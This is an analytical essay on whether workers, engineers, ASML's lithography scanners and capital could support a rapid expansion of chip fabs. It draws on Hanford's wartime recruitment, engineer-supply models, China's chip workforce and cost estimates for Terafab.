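Recruiters interviewed about 262,000 people and hired 94,307, or roughly two for every job at the peak. The whole project took 126 million work-hours. If those recruits did all the work, they averaged about 1,340 hours each, or 25 weeks at the site's usual 54 hours a week. The true average was probably lower, because the site must have hired some workers locally without the recruiters.

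A study at Hanford found that about half of the workers who quit or were dismissed had been there for four weeks or less. Dust storms drove so many to quit that workers called the dust "termination powder". Turnover was also high across the atomic bomb project, which made more than 600,000 hires by the end of 1946 and lost more than 560,000 people, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. A builder planning for a peak of 45,000 workers at a remote site should therefore expect to recruit at least twice that number.

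### Which trades were short, and what it delayed

In the summer of 1943, laborers arrived much faster than craftsmen, so DuPont briefly slowed its recruitment of laborers to keep the crews balanced. Pipefitters, welders, electricians, carpenters and millwrights (who install machinery) remained scarce. Overall, the project had fewer workers than it needed for the first two-thirds of construction.

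The worst labor shortage at the second reactor was of pipefitters, and it lasted from July to the start of September 1944. The piping contractor had already flown in four planeloads of them when the Army agreed to release 200 more. This suggests the site was short of hundreds of pipefitters at that point, rather than thousands.

The shortages do not appear to have delayed Hanford much. The first reactor building was finished three weeks late, but the Manhattan District blamed equipment delays. The areas around the other two reactors met their completion dates.

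However, those dates already allowed for a shortage of workers. In March 1944 managers revised the timetable for the plants that separated plutonium from the used fuel, mainly to match the labor they expected to have. Work on the western group of these plants began in June 1943 but was 3 percent complete by the end of the year. The eastern plant was 6 percent complete after nine months, and crews finished it in the next ten. More workers would have helped early on, but perhaps not much. In September 1943 designers had issued fewer than a fifth of the drawings, so crews could not yet have built most of the plants.

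### Pay, hours and the camp

DuPont could not outbid other employers on hourly pay, because the Department of Labor had set wage rates for the project in February 1943. It could offer more hours, and in September it lengthened the standard week from 48 hours to 54. At peak employment, the longer week added as much labor as about 5,600 extra workers on the old schedule, if people worked as well in the added hours. Steamfitters sometimes worked six ten-hour days.

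From November 1943 the project paid the train fare of recruits who stayed for four months with good attendance, and the fare home if they stayed for three more. Arrivals rose immediately, although officials could not say how much of the increase was due to the offer. Recruitment as a whole cost about $52 per hire. The total was nearly $5 million, or 1.4 percent of the $348 million construction cost.

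Recruiters worked in 47 states, but at first some of the workers they hired left as soon as they arrived. Their trains reached the nearest town in the middle of the night, when nobody was there to meet them and they had nowhere to sleep. DuPont sent a welcoming committee to every train and opened a bunkhouse. The Army ran most of the project's transport, including about 900 buses that took workers to their jobs. Federal agencies gave the area larger rations of gasoline, ice cream and beer.

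Hanford needed barracks to attract workers, but building up to ten a week took carpenters and others away from the plant. In January 1944 managers began buying prefabricated plywood huts to free some of those workers. The last barracks opened in May, a month before the workforce peaked. Any builder that sends tens of thousands of people to an isolated fab site will have the same problem, unless it uses prefabricated housing from the start.

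### Special recruiting drives

DuPont and the government also tried several drives aimed at particular groups of workers.

| Method | Period | Workers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing Americans on their way home from war projects in Alaska and Canada | October to December 1943 | Almost none |
| Asking union officials around the country to refer members | October to November 1943 | Almost none |
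| Letting federal employment offices hire people directly | November 1943 | 1,123 carpenters and laborers |
| Recruiting Spanish-speaking Americans | February to April 1944 | 54 |
| Borrowing electricians from less urgent work for 90 days | From July 1944 | About 230 electricians and 90 linemen |
| Releasing soldiers who were plumbers or pipefitters | From September 1944 | 198 |

The last two were small, but they brought in the trades Hanford lacked by taking skilled people from jobs they already had. The electricians kept their seniority with their old employers, which made it easier to leave for three months, and enough came to keep the electrical work on schedule. The soldiers went into the reserves and earned civilian wages. The Manhattan District thought their arrival also helped by showing everyone else how important the work was.

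The project also competed with the armed forces for men. Recruiters favored men the military was unlikely to take, and by March 1944 half of DuPont's men were 38 or older. DuPont handled about 14,700 draft cases, and roughly 60 percent of the decisions were in its favor.

Unions relaxed the boundaries between trades, letting boilermakers and machinists do pipefitting and carpenters work as millwrights. The pipefitters' union also cleared the soldiers for work whether or not they were members. According to the official history, it is doubtful that the plant would have been finished on time without these concessions. The project lost only about 0.01 percent of all work-hours to strikes and other stoppages.

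DuPont ran training courses too, and it simplified some of the work. It converted woodworking machines to shape the graphite and fixed each one at a single setting, so nobody had to adjust it for each block. Inspectors tested the aluminum tubes under water pressure, along with many other parts. These methods let less experienced people make accurate parts, but skilled workers still had to assemble the reactor.

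### Racial segregation

About 15,000 African Americans worked at Hanford under segregation, according to the National Park Service's *People of Hanford*. Most were assigned to general labor crews, which were separated by race and usually had white foremen, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *On the Job*. In the summer of 1943, general labor jobs were the easiest to fill. Some Black workers could presumably have done skilled jobs, or learned them, if given the chance.

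Segregated housing also limited recruitment. DuPont's contract banned discrimination, but the official history says that Black workers asked for separate quarters. Whoever first proposed them, separate quarters meant that a Black recruit could not take an empty bed in a white barracks. Black families had even less choice, because their trailer camp had fewer than 80 spaces and did not open fully until June 1944, while the main camp for white families had more than 3,000.

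Officials thought the same way about Spanish-speaking workers. They saw housing them as a "potential racial problem" and arranged a separate camp before they began recruiting. They ended the recruiting drive after about three months.

### Hanford compared with a modern fab

Hanford's peak construction workforce could have staffed 9 to 15 fabs at once, assuming 3,000 to 5,000 builders each, the range suggested by TSMC's site in Arizona. But its total of 126 million work-hours would build only three or four very large fabs, at Exyte's figure of 30 to 40 million hours each. Total hours are the fairer comparison because Hanford's work was done in two years, while an American fab usually takes three or four years.

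A takeoff-scale buildout would be much larger than Hanford. If chip capacity doubled every three years, the industry would need about 220,000 builders at the start, or five times Hanford's peak. By the seventh year it would need 1.1 million, or 24 times Hanford's peak. These workers could be spread over several countries, but they would all have to work at the same time.

### Could the same methods staff a hundred fabs?

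A hundred fabs with 3,000 to 5,000 builders each would need 300,000 to 500,000 people, or 7 to 11 times Hanford's peak workforce. Scaled up by the same factor, the Army's release of pipefitters would be 1,400 to 2,200 people, and the loan of electricians would be 1,600 to 2,500. The United States has about 1.3 million electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, so transfers of that size look manageable. Ordinary recruitment would be harder, because at Hanford's rate of turnover, building a hundred fabs would take 600,000 to a million hires.

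Some of those workers could leave jobs building offices, houses and other projects that can wait. Wartime priorities moved workers this way, and fab companies might do the same by paying more. But priority helps a project only when other employers give up workers. One plant could borrow a few hundred electricians from less urgent jobs without much trouble, but a hundred fabs could not all have priority over one another, even if they could take workers from housebuilders.

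DuPont never had enough workers at Hanford to staff all its building areas at once, so it ranked them and kept moving scarce craftsmen to whichever was due to start up next. According to a note on one of the Manhattan District's workforce charts, managers pulled pipefitters from other work for the second reactor. In August 1944 managers put that reactor ahead of one of the western separation plants. In October work on the reactors slowed because some of their builders had gone to those plants.

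For a large group of fabs, this approach would produce the first chips sooner, but the last fab would open no earlier. Suppose each of 100 fabs needs 100 specialist pipefitters for a year, and only 2,500 are available. If they work on 25 fabs at a time, 25 open every year and the last open after four years. If they are divided evenly among all 100, each fab has a quarter of the specialists it needs, and none opens until the end of the fourth year.

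To finish sooner, the industry would need more specialists. If each of the 2,500 could train another specialist during the first year without falling behind on their own work, 5,000 would be available for the other 75 fabs, which would then take a year and a half instead of three years. That would work only if the trainees stayed much longer than most of Hanford's recruits did.

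## How fast the supply of engineers has grown: US oil and China's chip industry

Hanford could hire electricians and pipefitters who already knew their trades, but a chip industry that kept doubling would soon run out of trained engineers to hire. Training a new engineer takes four years of university and then one or two years in a fab. US oil companies and Chinese chipmakers have both tried to get many more engineers quickly. The oil companies relied mainly on high pay, while the Chinese government also paid for new degree programs.

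### Petroleum engineers

Petroleum engineers plan wells and work out how to get more oil and gas from them. Demand for them grew as oil prices climbed in the 2000s and companies began drilling in shale. Kuehn and Salzman (2018), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, compared inflation-adjusted median pay across branches of engineering from 2005 to 2014. Petroleum engineers were the only group whose pay rose sharply, and by 2014 they earned well over $100,000. Civil, industrial and mechanical engineers got almost no increase. Chemical engineers got slightly larger raises, probably because some worked for oil companies.

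Students responded, and by the mid-2010s US universities were producing several times as many petroleum engineers as in the early 2000s. But the price of oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016. Someone who started a degree in 2013, when job prospects looked excellent, graduated in 2017 into a much worse market. The number of graduates kept rising for a while after the crash because these students had enrolled before it.

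Petroleum engineering could grow this fast partly because it is so small. In 2010, mining, which includes oil and gas extraction, employed about 34,000 of the 1.95 million engineers in the United States. Chip factories have a similar advantage, since their roughly 80,000 scientists and engineers equal about 4 percent of all US engineers in 2010. The 104,000 extra engineers in McKinsey's forecast equal about 5 percent.

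Employers could also draw on people with engineering degrees who do other work. From 1993 to 2013, no more than about half of American workers with engineering degrees were working as engineers, according to Kuehn and Salzman. Some of the others could return to engineering, although many must have become managers or forgotten much of what they learned. About a third of working engineers have no engineering degree, so employers already hire people without the usual qualifications.

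### Freeman's cobweb model

The delay between enrolling and graduating can make the supply of engineers swing back and forth. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, applied a standard economic model of such swings to engineering. The model is named for the cobweb shape the swings trace on a graph of supply and demand. In its simplest form, students choose their degree based on current pay. High pay attracts too many students, so pay falls when they graduate, and too few enroll in the next class.

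A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that 1,000 engineers normally graduate each year and start on $80,000. A boom then raises starting pay to $100,000. With pay in thousands of dollars, students and employers behave as follows:

*Graduates four years from now = 1,000 + 40 × (starting pay now − 80)*

*Starting pay = 100 − 0.02 × (graduates − 1,000)*

| Years after the boom begins | Graduates that year | Starting pay |
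|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 1,800 | $84,000 |
| 8 | 1,160 | $96,800 |
| 12 | 1,672 | $86,600 |
| Eventually | 1,444 | $91,100 |

The swings shrink because the product of the two responses (40 × 0.02 = 0.8) is less than one. If students reacted more strongly to pay, so that the product exceeded one, each swing would be larger than the last.

A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), repeated Freeman's analysis for 1948 to 1972 and extended it to 1986. The model closely matched actual enrollment. Research and development spending and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' earnings both mattered a lot.

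Immigration can dampen the swings. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) notes that the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990. Employers can now get more engineers within about a year instead of waiting four, so pay moves less.

### How strongly students respond to pay

The simple cobweb assumes that students never learn from previous booms. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, built a model that lets them look ahead. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version, which has four equations:

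- Engineers' pay depends on how many engineers there are and on the demand for them.
- The number of new entrants depends on the pay they expect over their careers, on the attractions of other professions and on how many people entered the year before.
- The stock of engineers is last year's stock, minus those who left, plus the new entrants.
- Expected career prospects are the total of expected future earnings in engineering, with distant years counting for less.

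Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about how students form expectations, including one based only on current pay, which produces the cobweb. Students seemed to look ahead at least somewhat. For example, fewer freshmen chose engineering when engineering schools were already full, presumably because they foresaw more competition for jobs. Enrollment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects.

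In the invented example, students with perfect foresight would avoid the swings. They would know that 1,800 graduates were too many, so 1,444 would graduate in the fourth year and start at a salary of $91,100. Real students fall somewhere in between. They cannot predict when a boom will end, and even economists may recognize a turning point only years later.

A temporary increase in funding can also reduce the number of graduates later. *Enrollment Responses To Labour Market Conditions* (Shimotsu and Majumdar, 2006) applied a model of this kind to Canada. After a one-time increase in research and development, the number of science graduates first rose, then fell below its normal level and stayed there for a long time while the market absorbed the extra graduates.

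The economist Romer was much less confident that American universities respond to demand. Universities awarded no more engineering degrees in 1995 than in 1981, although the number had risen and fallen in between. Among white students, 9 percent planned to major in engineering when they started college, but only 5 percent of those who graduated had done so. Romer suggested that universities were protecting the balance between their departments, so a physics or mathematics department with too many students could respond by keeping its courses hard.

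Both views could be right, because a small field like petroleum engineering can grow by attracting students who would otherwise have studied mechanical or civil engineering, even if the total number of engineers barely changes. Chipmakers could do the same for several years. They would have more trouble if toolmakers, power companies and robot factories were recruiting the same students.

Forward-looking students would also ask how long a chip boom could last. Suppose that capacity doubles every three years and 3 percent of engineers leave the industry annually. The industry would then have to hire new engineers equal to about 29 percent of its existing engineering workforce each year, 26 percent for growth and 3 percent for replacement. If growth stopped, it would need only the 3 percent, so hiring would fall by about 90 percent. A student who expected growth to stop before graduation, or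 who expected AI to take over most of an engineer's desk work, would be sensible to study something else.

### The growth of China's chip workforce

China began its current push in 2014 with national guidelines for the chip industry and a state investment fund of about $21 billion. It added $35 billion in 2019. *The Training, Education, and Deployment of Semiconductor/IC Talent in China* (Simon, 2023), which was testimony to a US congressional commission, put the industry's workforce at 541,000 by 2021. A later semi-official report counted 570,700 at the end of 2021, according to *China’s chip talent pool will lag far behind the 789,000 people needed* (Cao). If the first number is for the end of 2020, the workforce grew by 5.5 percent in 2021.

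Employment at China's large chip companies grew much faster. The 135 listed on stock exchanges together employed 456,600 people in 2021, 17.5 percent more than a year earlier, according to Li's *JW Insights Report releases latest profile of professionals*.

| Group | Period | Workforce | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | About one year, to the end of 2021 | 541,000 to 570,700 | 5.5% | 13 years |
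| 135 listed companies | 2020 to 2021 | 388,000 to 456,600 | 17.5% | 4.3 years |
| Forecast demand | End of 2021 to 2024 | 570,700 to 789,000 | 11.4% | 6.4 years |

The listed companies added about 68,000 people, while the whole industry added about 30,000. This could happen if the listed companies hired many workers from smaller chip companies. The two counts may also cover different people, since a listed company's total can include staff abroad or in other lines of business. The figure for the whole industry is a better measure of how fast a country can add chip workers, but it covers only one year.

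Recruitment figures suggest that people changed jobs very often. Simon cites a report by the recruitment company 51job, which put recruitment in 2021 at 236,000 people from the job market and 67,000 from campuses. If these are actual hires rather than advertised positions, companies hired about ten people for every job the industry added, compared with about three in wartime shipyards.

### The forecast shortage

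Forecasters said that China would be short of more than 200,000 chip workers. JW Insights expected the industry to need 766,500 workers in 2023, and the report Cao describes gave a figure of 789,000 by 2024. The industry already had 570,700 workers at the end of 2021, about 196,000 fewer than the first forecast and 218,000 fewer than the second. The predicted shortage therefore seems to be all the expected growth, with no allowance for hiring in the meantime.

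Another report, by Arm China and Beyond Consulting, found that companies wanted 199,300 people in 2022 but only 164,300 were available, according to DIGITIMES, a gap of about 35,000. That is a much more believable measure of a shortage. Cao reports that the average salary for core positions in the first nine months of 2022 was 12 percent higher than a year earlier, so companies were competing for staff.

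China already had enough graduates on paper. About 210,000 people completed chip-related degrees in 2020, but only 13.8 percent of them joined the industry:

*210,000 × 0.138 = about 29,000*

If the industry had persuaded twice as many graduates to join, it would have recruited 58,000 people, or about 10 percent of its 2021 workforce. That would have nearly matched the forecast growth of 11.4 percent a year, provided that experienced recruits replaced everyone who left. The industry would not have had to wait four years for these students, because they had already graduated.

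### New degree programs and the shortage of teachers

China's government expanded chip education anyway. Universities first offered a degree in chip design in 2003. In 2015 the government chose 26 universities to build model colleges of microelectronics, and later added two more. By the early 2020s, over 100 universities had a chip-related major. In 2020 the government made chip science and engineering a top-level academic discipline, which makes it easier for universities to create courses and hire professors. It also funded centers where universities and companies would teach together, including one at Fudan University in Shanghai that received 470 million yuan.

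Many of the graduates were not ready for the work. Simon writes that only 42 of the universities produced high-caliber graduates. Textbooks were out of date, teachers had little contact with companies, and many universities had no production equipment for students to practice on. Private schools opened to fill the gap, offering courses of several months, mostly in designing and checking chips. They also struggled to find competent teachers and were soon poaching them from one another.

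沈 (2021) explains in a trade newspaper article, *集成电路产业需创建新的人才培养范式*, why companies did not do more of the teaching. A company that paid for a joint program with a university could not make the students stay, and some went to its competitors. Each program was also too small to be worth much effort. Universities judged their teachers largely by papers, prizes and research projects, so good engineers had little reason to take teaching jobs. People interviewed for the article suggested hiring retired engineers and giving young teachers time off to work in industry. A country planning a fast buildout could adopt both ideas cheaply, years in advance.

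### Workers and advanced output

China's output of leading-edge chips did not grow as much as its workforce. In 2021 factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, supplied about a sixth, by value, of the chips the country used. Simon expected few of the new fabs due in 2024 and 2025 to work at the cutting edge, because the United States and its allies restricted sales of the necessary equipment. In October 2022 the US also barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip plants in China without permission, which cut off some of the most experienced people.

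Over 40 percent of the jobs forecast for 2024 were in chip design, and some of the rest were in packaging, so many of the added workers would not make wafers. The number of Chinese design companies tripled from 736 in 2015 to 2,218 in 2020.

The restrictions make it very hard to work out how much the additional engineers contributed. The engineers may have helped a lot in China's existing advanced fabs, because printing fine patterns with older machines takes more steps and more skill. But a fab without suitable machines cannot make leading-edge chips however many engineers it hires. China's experience is therefore good evidence of how fast a chip workforce can grow, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much leading-edge output each new worker would add if tools were plentiful.

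### How fast experienced engineers can train newcomers

Graduates become useful process engineers by working beside experienced ones, so the number of experienced engineers limits how quickly the workforce can grow. Suppose that each one can train *m* newcomers in *τ* years, and that newcomers can start teaching as soon as they finish. Then:

*Trained engineers after t years ≤ trained engineers now × (1 + m)^(t/τ)*

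If each engineer trains one newcomer at a time, *m* is 1 and the workforce can at most double every *τ* years. That allows growth of up to 100 percent a year if training takes one year, or 41 percent a year if it takes two.

That is generous, because newly trained engineers are seldom ready to teach. Suppose training takes two years and a new engineer needs two more years of practice before taking a trainee. The industry starts with 100 engineers who can all teach. After two years it has 200, but only the original 100 can take new trainees at that point, so after four years it has 300 rather than 400. By then 200 can teach, so after six years it has 500.

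| Years | One year of training | Two years of training | Two years of training, then two of practice before teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 300 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 800 | 500 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,200 | 1,300 |

Growth in the last column settles at about 27 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.9 years. This is just enough for Aschenbrenner's forecast, and it produces ten times as many engineers within a decade. A lack of teachers would therefore not rule out a takeoff-scale buildout over ten years, but it would rule out one over five years unless the training changed.

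If 10 percent of engineers left the industry each year, annual growth in the last column would fall from 27 to about 14 percent. The workforce would then double only every five years, roughly as fast as chip capacity is already growing.

Companies could try to raise *m*. ASML planned for each trainer at its center in Taiwan to teach about 26 engineers a year. At that ratio, a chipmaker could give classes to one newcomer per experienced engineer each year by making only about 4 percent of its experienced engineers full-time teachers. Hands-on training would be harder to expand, because a process engineer has to practice finding real faults in a working fab. AI could help supervise that practice, as it might for construction apprentices. If it let each engineer train three people at once instead of one, the workforce could double every year even with two years of training, provided that new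 engineers could teach as soon as they finished.

### Hiring from rivals

A company can get around the limit by hiring engineers trained elsewhere. China recruited aggressively in Taiwan and the United States, and Tesla has advertised in Taiwan for engineers to work on Terafab. For a company with no experienced staff, this may be the only quick way to start.

Hiring engineers from other companies does little for the world's supply. Suppose two chipmakers have 1,000 experienced engineers each, and every engineer can train one newcomer in two years. If neither hires from the other, each will have 2,000 engineers after two years. If the first starts by hiring 500 engineers from the second, it will have 3,000 and the second will have 1,000, but the total will still be 4,000. Visas for foreign engineers similarly move engineers between countries without adding to the total, unless they bring in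 people who would otherwise have left the industry.

Romer argued that if the number of scientists and engineers in research is fixed, companies cannot all employ more of them, and extra spending only raises their pay. He cited Austan Goolsbee's study of the US defense buildup from 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending as a share of the economy rose by 11 percent. Goolsbee estimated that the increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent.

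Poaching can even reduce the total number of engineers, because a company that expects to lose its trainees will train fewer. The founder of a Chinese chip school described people whose salaries had tripled after they moved between three companies, none of which benefited much. Frequent moves also interrupt training and scatter experienced engineers among start-ups that may never produce a chip.

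There are exceptions. An engineer with nobody to train at a shrinking company might train several people at a new one. Competition also raises pay, which attracts students, though they will not graduate for four years. Engineers from other industries can arrive sooner, but each will still need an experienced colleague to learn from.

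## ASML's machines and the money for fabs as rival limits

Even with enough builders and engineers, the chip industry would need machines for its fabs and investors to pay for them. The most important machines come from ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands.

Chipmakers print circuits with light. A machine called a scanner projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material, then moves to the next spot and repeats the pattern until the wafer is covered. A chip needs many patterned layers, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Its deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nanometers or more. The best DUV machines, immersion scanners, sharpen the pattern with a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

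A leading-edge fab prints its finest layers with EUV scanners and the rest with DUV. ASML, Nikon and Canon all sell DUV scanners, but only ASML sells EUV. A fab without EUV can print a fine layer with several DUV exposures, but this takes more steps and produces more faulty chips.

### Output and plans to 2028

ASML sold 44 EUV scanners in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Four of the 48 were High-NA scanners, a newer type that prints finer lines. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV scanners and 130 immersion scanners. It planned to make 30 percent more of both in 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028.

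By October, ASML was saying that its planned output would not fully meet demand in either year, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026). *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company is studying a larger increase for 2028 and that some customers are already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030. These are forecasts rather than firm orders, and a chipmaker that fears a shortage has a reason to ask for more machines than it needs.

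If scanner output grows by 30 percent a year, chip capacity will at first grow more slowly, because the new machines add to a large existing stock. SEMI projects that leading-edge capacity will grow by 14 percent a year. If the 44 standard EUV scanners sold in 2025 increased the number in use by the same 14 percent, about 310 were in use when the year began.

| Year | Standard EUV scanners | Estimated growth in scanners in use |
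|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 sold | 14% (assumed) |
| 2026 | 65 | 18% |
| 2027 | 85 | 20% |
| 2028 | 110, if ASML goes ahead | 22% |

At 22 percent a year, capacity would double in about three and a half years. If ASML kept raising output by 30 percent a year after 2028, the number of scanners in use would reach ten times its 2025 level in 2036, just too late for a takeoff-scale buildout that started in 2026.

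Output per scanner is also rising. The newest standard EUV model processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. ASML also upgrades older machines in customers' fabs, which adds output without a new building. If such improvements raised the output of the whole stock of scanners by only 1.5 percent a year, capacity would reach ten times its 2025 level by the end of 2035. Newer chips may use up some of this gain, because they tend to need EUV for more of their layers. The rest of the fab also has to keep pace with the faster scanners.

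### The claim that Terafab would need 70 years of output

Tom's Hardware estimated that Terafab's processor fabs would need 12,600 scanners, assuming 126 fabs with 100 scanners each. It said ASML shipped 179 scanners in 2025 and concluded that filling the order at that rate would take 70 years.

The 179 consists of 48 EUV and 131 immersion scanners. It excludes 148 DUV scanners without immersion, which print coarser layers. A fab's 100 scanners would include some of these, so the total of 327 is a better number to divide by. ASML (2026) reports that 27 of the 327 were used machines.

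| Scanners a year | Time to make 12,600 |
|---|---|
| 179 (EUV and immersion sold in 2025) | 70 years |
| 300 (all new scanners sold in 2025) | 42 years |
| 327 (all scanners sold in 2025) | 39 years |
| 418 (all scanners sold in 2024) | 30 years |
| 327 in the first year, then 30% more each year | Just under 10 years |

The choice of divisor matters much less than whether output grows. ASML now plans to raise its output of its most advanced types of machine by 30 percent in a single year, although Tom's Hardware had argued that it could not scale up in a reasonable time. With the corrected count of 131 processor fabs, the first four calculated times would be about 4 percent longer and the last about 1 percent longer.

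Counting all scanners together can also make the problem look easier than it is, because a fab cannot use a spare DUV machine in place of a missing EUV one. If 20 of each fab's 100 scanners were EUV, a number chosen only for illustration, 126 fabs would need 2,520 EUV machines. Making them would take 53 years at the 2025 rate and 39 years at the 2026 rate. If output grew by 30 percent a year from 65 machines, it would again take just under ten years.

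In every case, Terafab would have to buy everything ASML made. In 2025 a third of the machines ASML sold went to China, according to Tom's Hardware, and most of the rest went to chipmakers that would not give up their places in the queue.

### What limits ASML and its suppliers

ASML isn't short of money. In 2025 it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders and spent only €1.6 billion on property, plant and equipment, down from €2.1 billion the year before. In late 2024 it thought annual sales might reach €44 billion to €60 billion by 2030. It now expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026. Part of the shortage therefore exists because ASML did not expect so much demand so soon, a reasonable mistake in an industry with a history of slumps.

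ASML is short of space, or soon would be. It held its January 2026 press conference in Eindhoven, where it plans to expand, and said there was "nothing there to see yet", according to Statementdog's transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Building those factories would also take workers, though far fewer than the fabs they supply.

ASML also depends on 5,100 suppliers. The most important is Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company that makes all the lenses and mirrors for ASML's scanners. ASML cannot increase output by 30 percent unless Zeiss does too. ASML says it has been changing how it works with suppliers so that all of them, not just a few, share its long-term targets.

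The physical work is slow. The Samsung engineer who expects AI to speed up chip production only a little puts assembly of an EUV scanner at four to five months, or seven to nine including installation, with 12 to 18 months between order and delivery. But a long production time delays each machine without limiting how many a company can make at once:

*Scanners in assembly = scanners finished per year × years to assemble each one*

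ASML makes 65 machines a year and takes five months to assemble each one, so it has about 27 in assembly at any time. To finish 650 a year at the same speed, it would need about 270 in assembly, with ten times the floor space, parts and assembly workers. Likewise, Zeiss may be unable to polish a mirror any faster, but it can polish more at once with more equipment and more people who can operate it.

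Production time matters most when demand jumps unexpectedly. Suppose a mirror factory takes two years to build, a scanner takes another year to make and deliver, and a wafer takes several months to pass through the fab. Even with unlimited money and staff, the first extra chips would appear more than three years after the decision to expand. If toolmakers expected the growth, they could start early and avoid most of that delay.

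ASML can add floor space more easily than people. It had just over 44,000 employees at the end of 2025, and a novice needs 18 months to learn to work independently on EUV machines. Tom's Hardware suggested that supplying Terafab might require as many people as Foxconn or Walmart employs. That assumes ASML would make 70 times as many scanners as in 2025, enough to finish the order in a single year. To finish it over ten years, ASML would need to make an average of 1,260 a year, a little under four times its 2025 total. At the same output per person, this would take about 170,000 employees.

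The true number would be lower, because ASML does not need four times as many researchers to make four times as many scanners. The company also tracks output per person and is using AI to find the best order for production steps. If output per production worker rose by 10 percent a year, expanding production by 30 percent a year would require 18 percent more workers each year. The number of pipefitters and process engineers would have to grow faster than that if fab capacity doubled every three years.

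A housing shortage could slow recruitment around Veldhoven, as it did at Hanford. ASML acknowledges that its growth has made affordable homes there scarcer, and it is investing in new housing. It is also simplifying its technology and IT departments, so it evidently isn't short of every kind of employee.

No published figures show how much staff limit scanner output compared with factory space, equipment or caution about demand. Given enough warning, companies can build factories and buy equipment, so over several years skilled staff are probably the main limit. To that extent, a shortage of scanners results from a shortage of workers in Germany and the Netherlands rather than in Arizona.

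### The labor in a fab's tools

The equipment in a $30 billion fab represents roughly 17,000 to 25,000 job-years at toolmakers. This estimate assumes that equipment accounts for half to three-quarters of the fab's cost, or $15 billion to $22.5 billion, and that other toolmakers have about the same sales per employee as ASML. ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, or about $39 billion, come to nearly $890,000 per employee.

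Making the fab's tools may take more labor than building the fab, at 17,000 to 25,000 job-years compared with 8,250 to 15,000 by the estimates used for Terafab. But many of the toolmakers' employees do research or repair older machines, and those jobs would not have to grow in proportion to output. If they make up half the total, the tools take 8,500 to 12,500 job-years, about the same as construction. Neither estimate for the tools includes workers at the toolmakers' suppliers, who cut the metal, polish the mirrors and wire the cabinets.

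Any estimate that counts only a fab's construction crews and permanent staff therefore misses the toolmakers' workers, who are about as numerous as the construction crews. They will be harder to find near a new fab but easier to retain, because they work in permanent factories and can move from one customer's order to the next instead of dispersing when a fab opens.

### Paying for the fabs

Tom's Hardware put the cost of Terafab at well over $4 trillion, and Bernstein put it at about $5 trillion. Bernstein's figure matches the low end of its range of 142 to 358 fabs, at $35 billion each. The high end would cost $12.5 trillion.

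Tom's Hardware assumed $30 billion for each processor fab and at least $20 billion for each memory fab. With the corrected numbers of fabs, that comes to:

*131 × $30 billion + 13 × $20 billion = $4.2 trillion*

A hundred packaging plants at $2 billion to $3.5 billion each would add $200 billion to $350 billion. If Bernstein's wafer totals already allowed for faulty chips, 114 fabs would be enough, costing about $3.3 trillion before packaging.

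If Terafab cost $4.2 trillion over ten years, that would be $420 billion a year, ten times what TSMC planned to invest in 2025. This annual figure is more useful than Tom's Hardware's comparisons with Nvidia's market value, then $4.3 trillion, and the US federal budget of about $7 trillion, because a company cannot spend its market value and the budget covers one year while Terafab would take many. The largest US technology companies together already spend several hundred billion dollars a year, mostly on data centers. As a group they might be able to pay for Terafab if they were convinced that its chips would sell, though Musk's companies could hardly do it alone.

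Sustained doubling would cost much more. The table is based on the estimate of 80 fabs in the world today and a price of $30 billion for each new fab, which is too high for memory fabs.

| Doubling time | Cost of new fabs in the first year | Cost of new fabs in the third year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $360 billion | $470 billion |
| 3 years | $620 billion | $990 billion |
| 2 years | $990 billion | $2 trillion |
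| 1 year | $2.4 trillion | $9.6 trillion |

In practice, companies would have to spend much of this money years earlier, while the fabs were under construction. The industry could afford the first two rows, since it already attracts investment on this scale. Doubling every year would cost more than the US federal budget by the third year, so it could continue only if AI had already made the economy much larger, or if robots had made fabs much cheaper.

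### Why fabs can outbid other employers

A commonly quoted figure puts labor below 2 percent of the cost of an advanced wafer. The numbers for an ordinary leading-edge fab give a similar result. Spread over five years, its $30 billion cost comes to $6 billion a year, or $25,000 for each of the 240,000 wafers it makes annually. A staff of 2,000, at an average of $100,000 each, adds $200 million a year, or about $830 per wafer.

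That makes labor 3 percent of the total, or nearly 5 percent at $150,000 per employee. Including materials and electricity would lower the share, while spreading the investment over more years would raise it. Technicians and operators alone, who make up about 61 percent of US fabrication staff, account for 2 percent. The reported figure may therefore be slightly low for an American fab, but it is the right order of magnitude.

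Construction labor is also a small part of the fab's cost. At $120,000 per job-year, 8,250 to 15,000 job-years come to $1 billion to $1.8 billion, or 3 to 6 percent of the total.

Fabs cost so much that a chipmaker should be willing to raise wages sharply to avoid opening late. If investors expect to earn 10 percent a year, each month's delay to a finished $30 billion fab costs them $250 million. That is more than the permanent staff earn in a year, so doubling their pay for a year would cost less than opening one month late. A homebuilder or a hospital cannot raise wages like that, because labor makes up far more of its costs.

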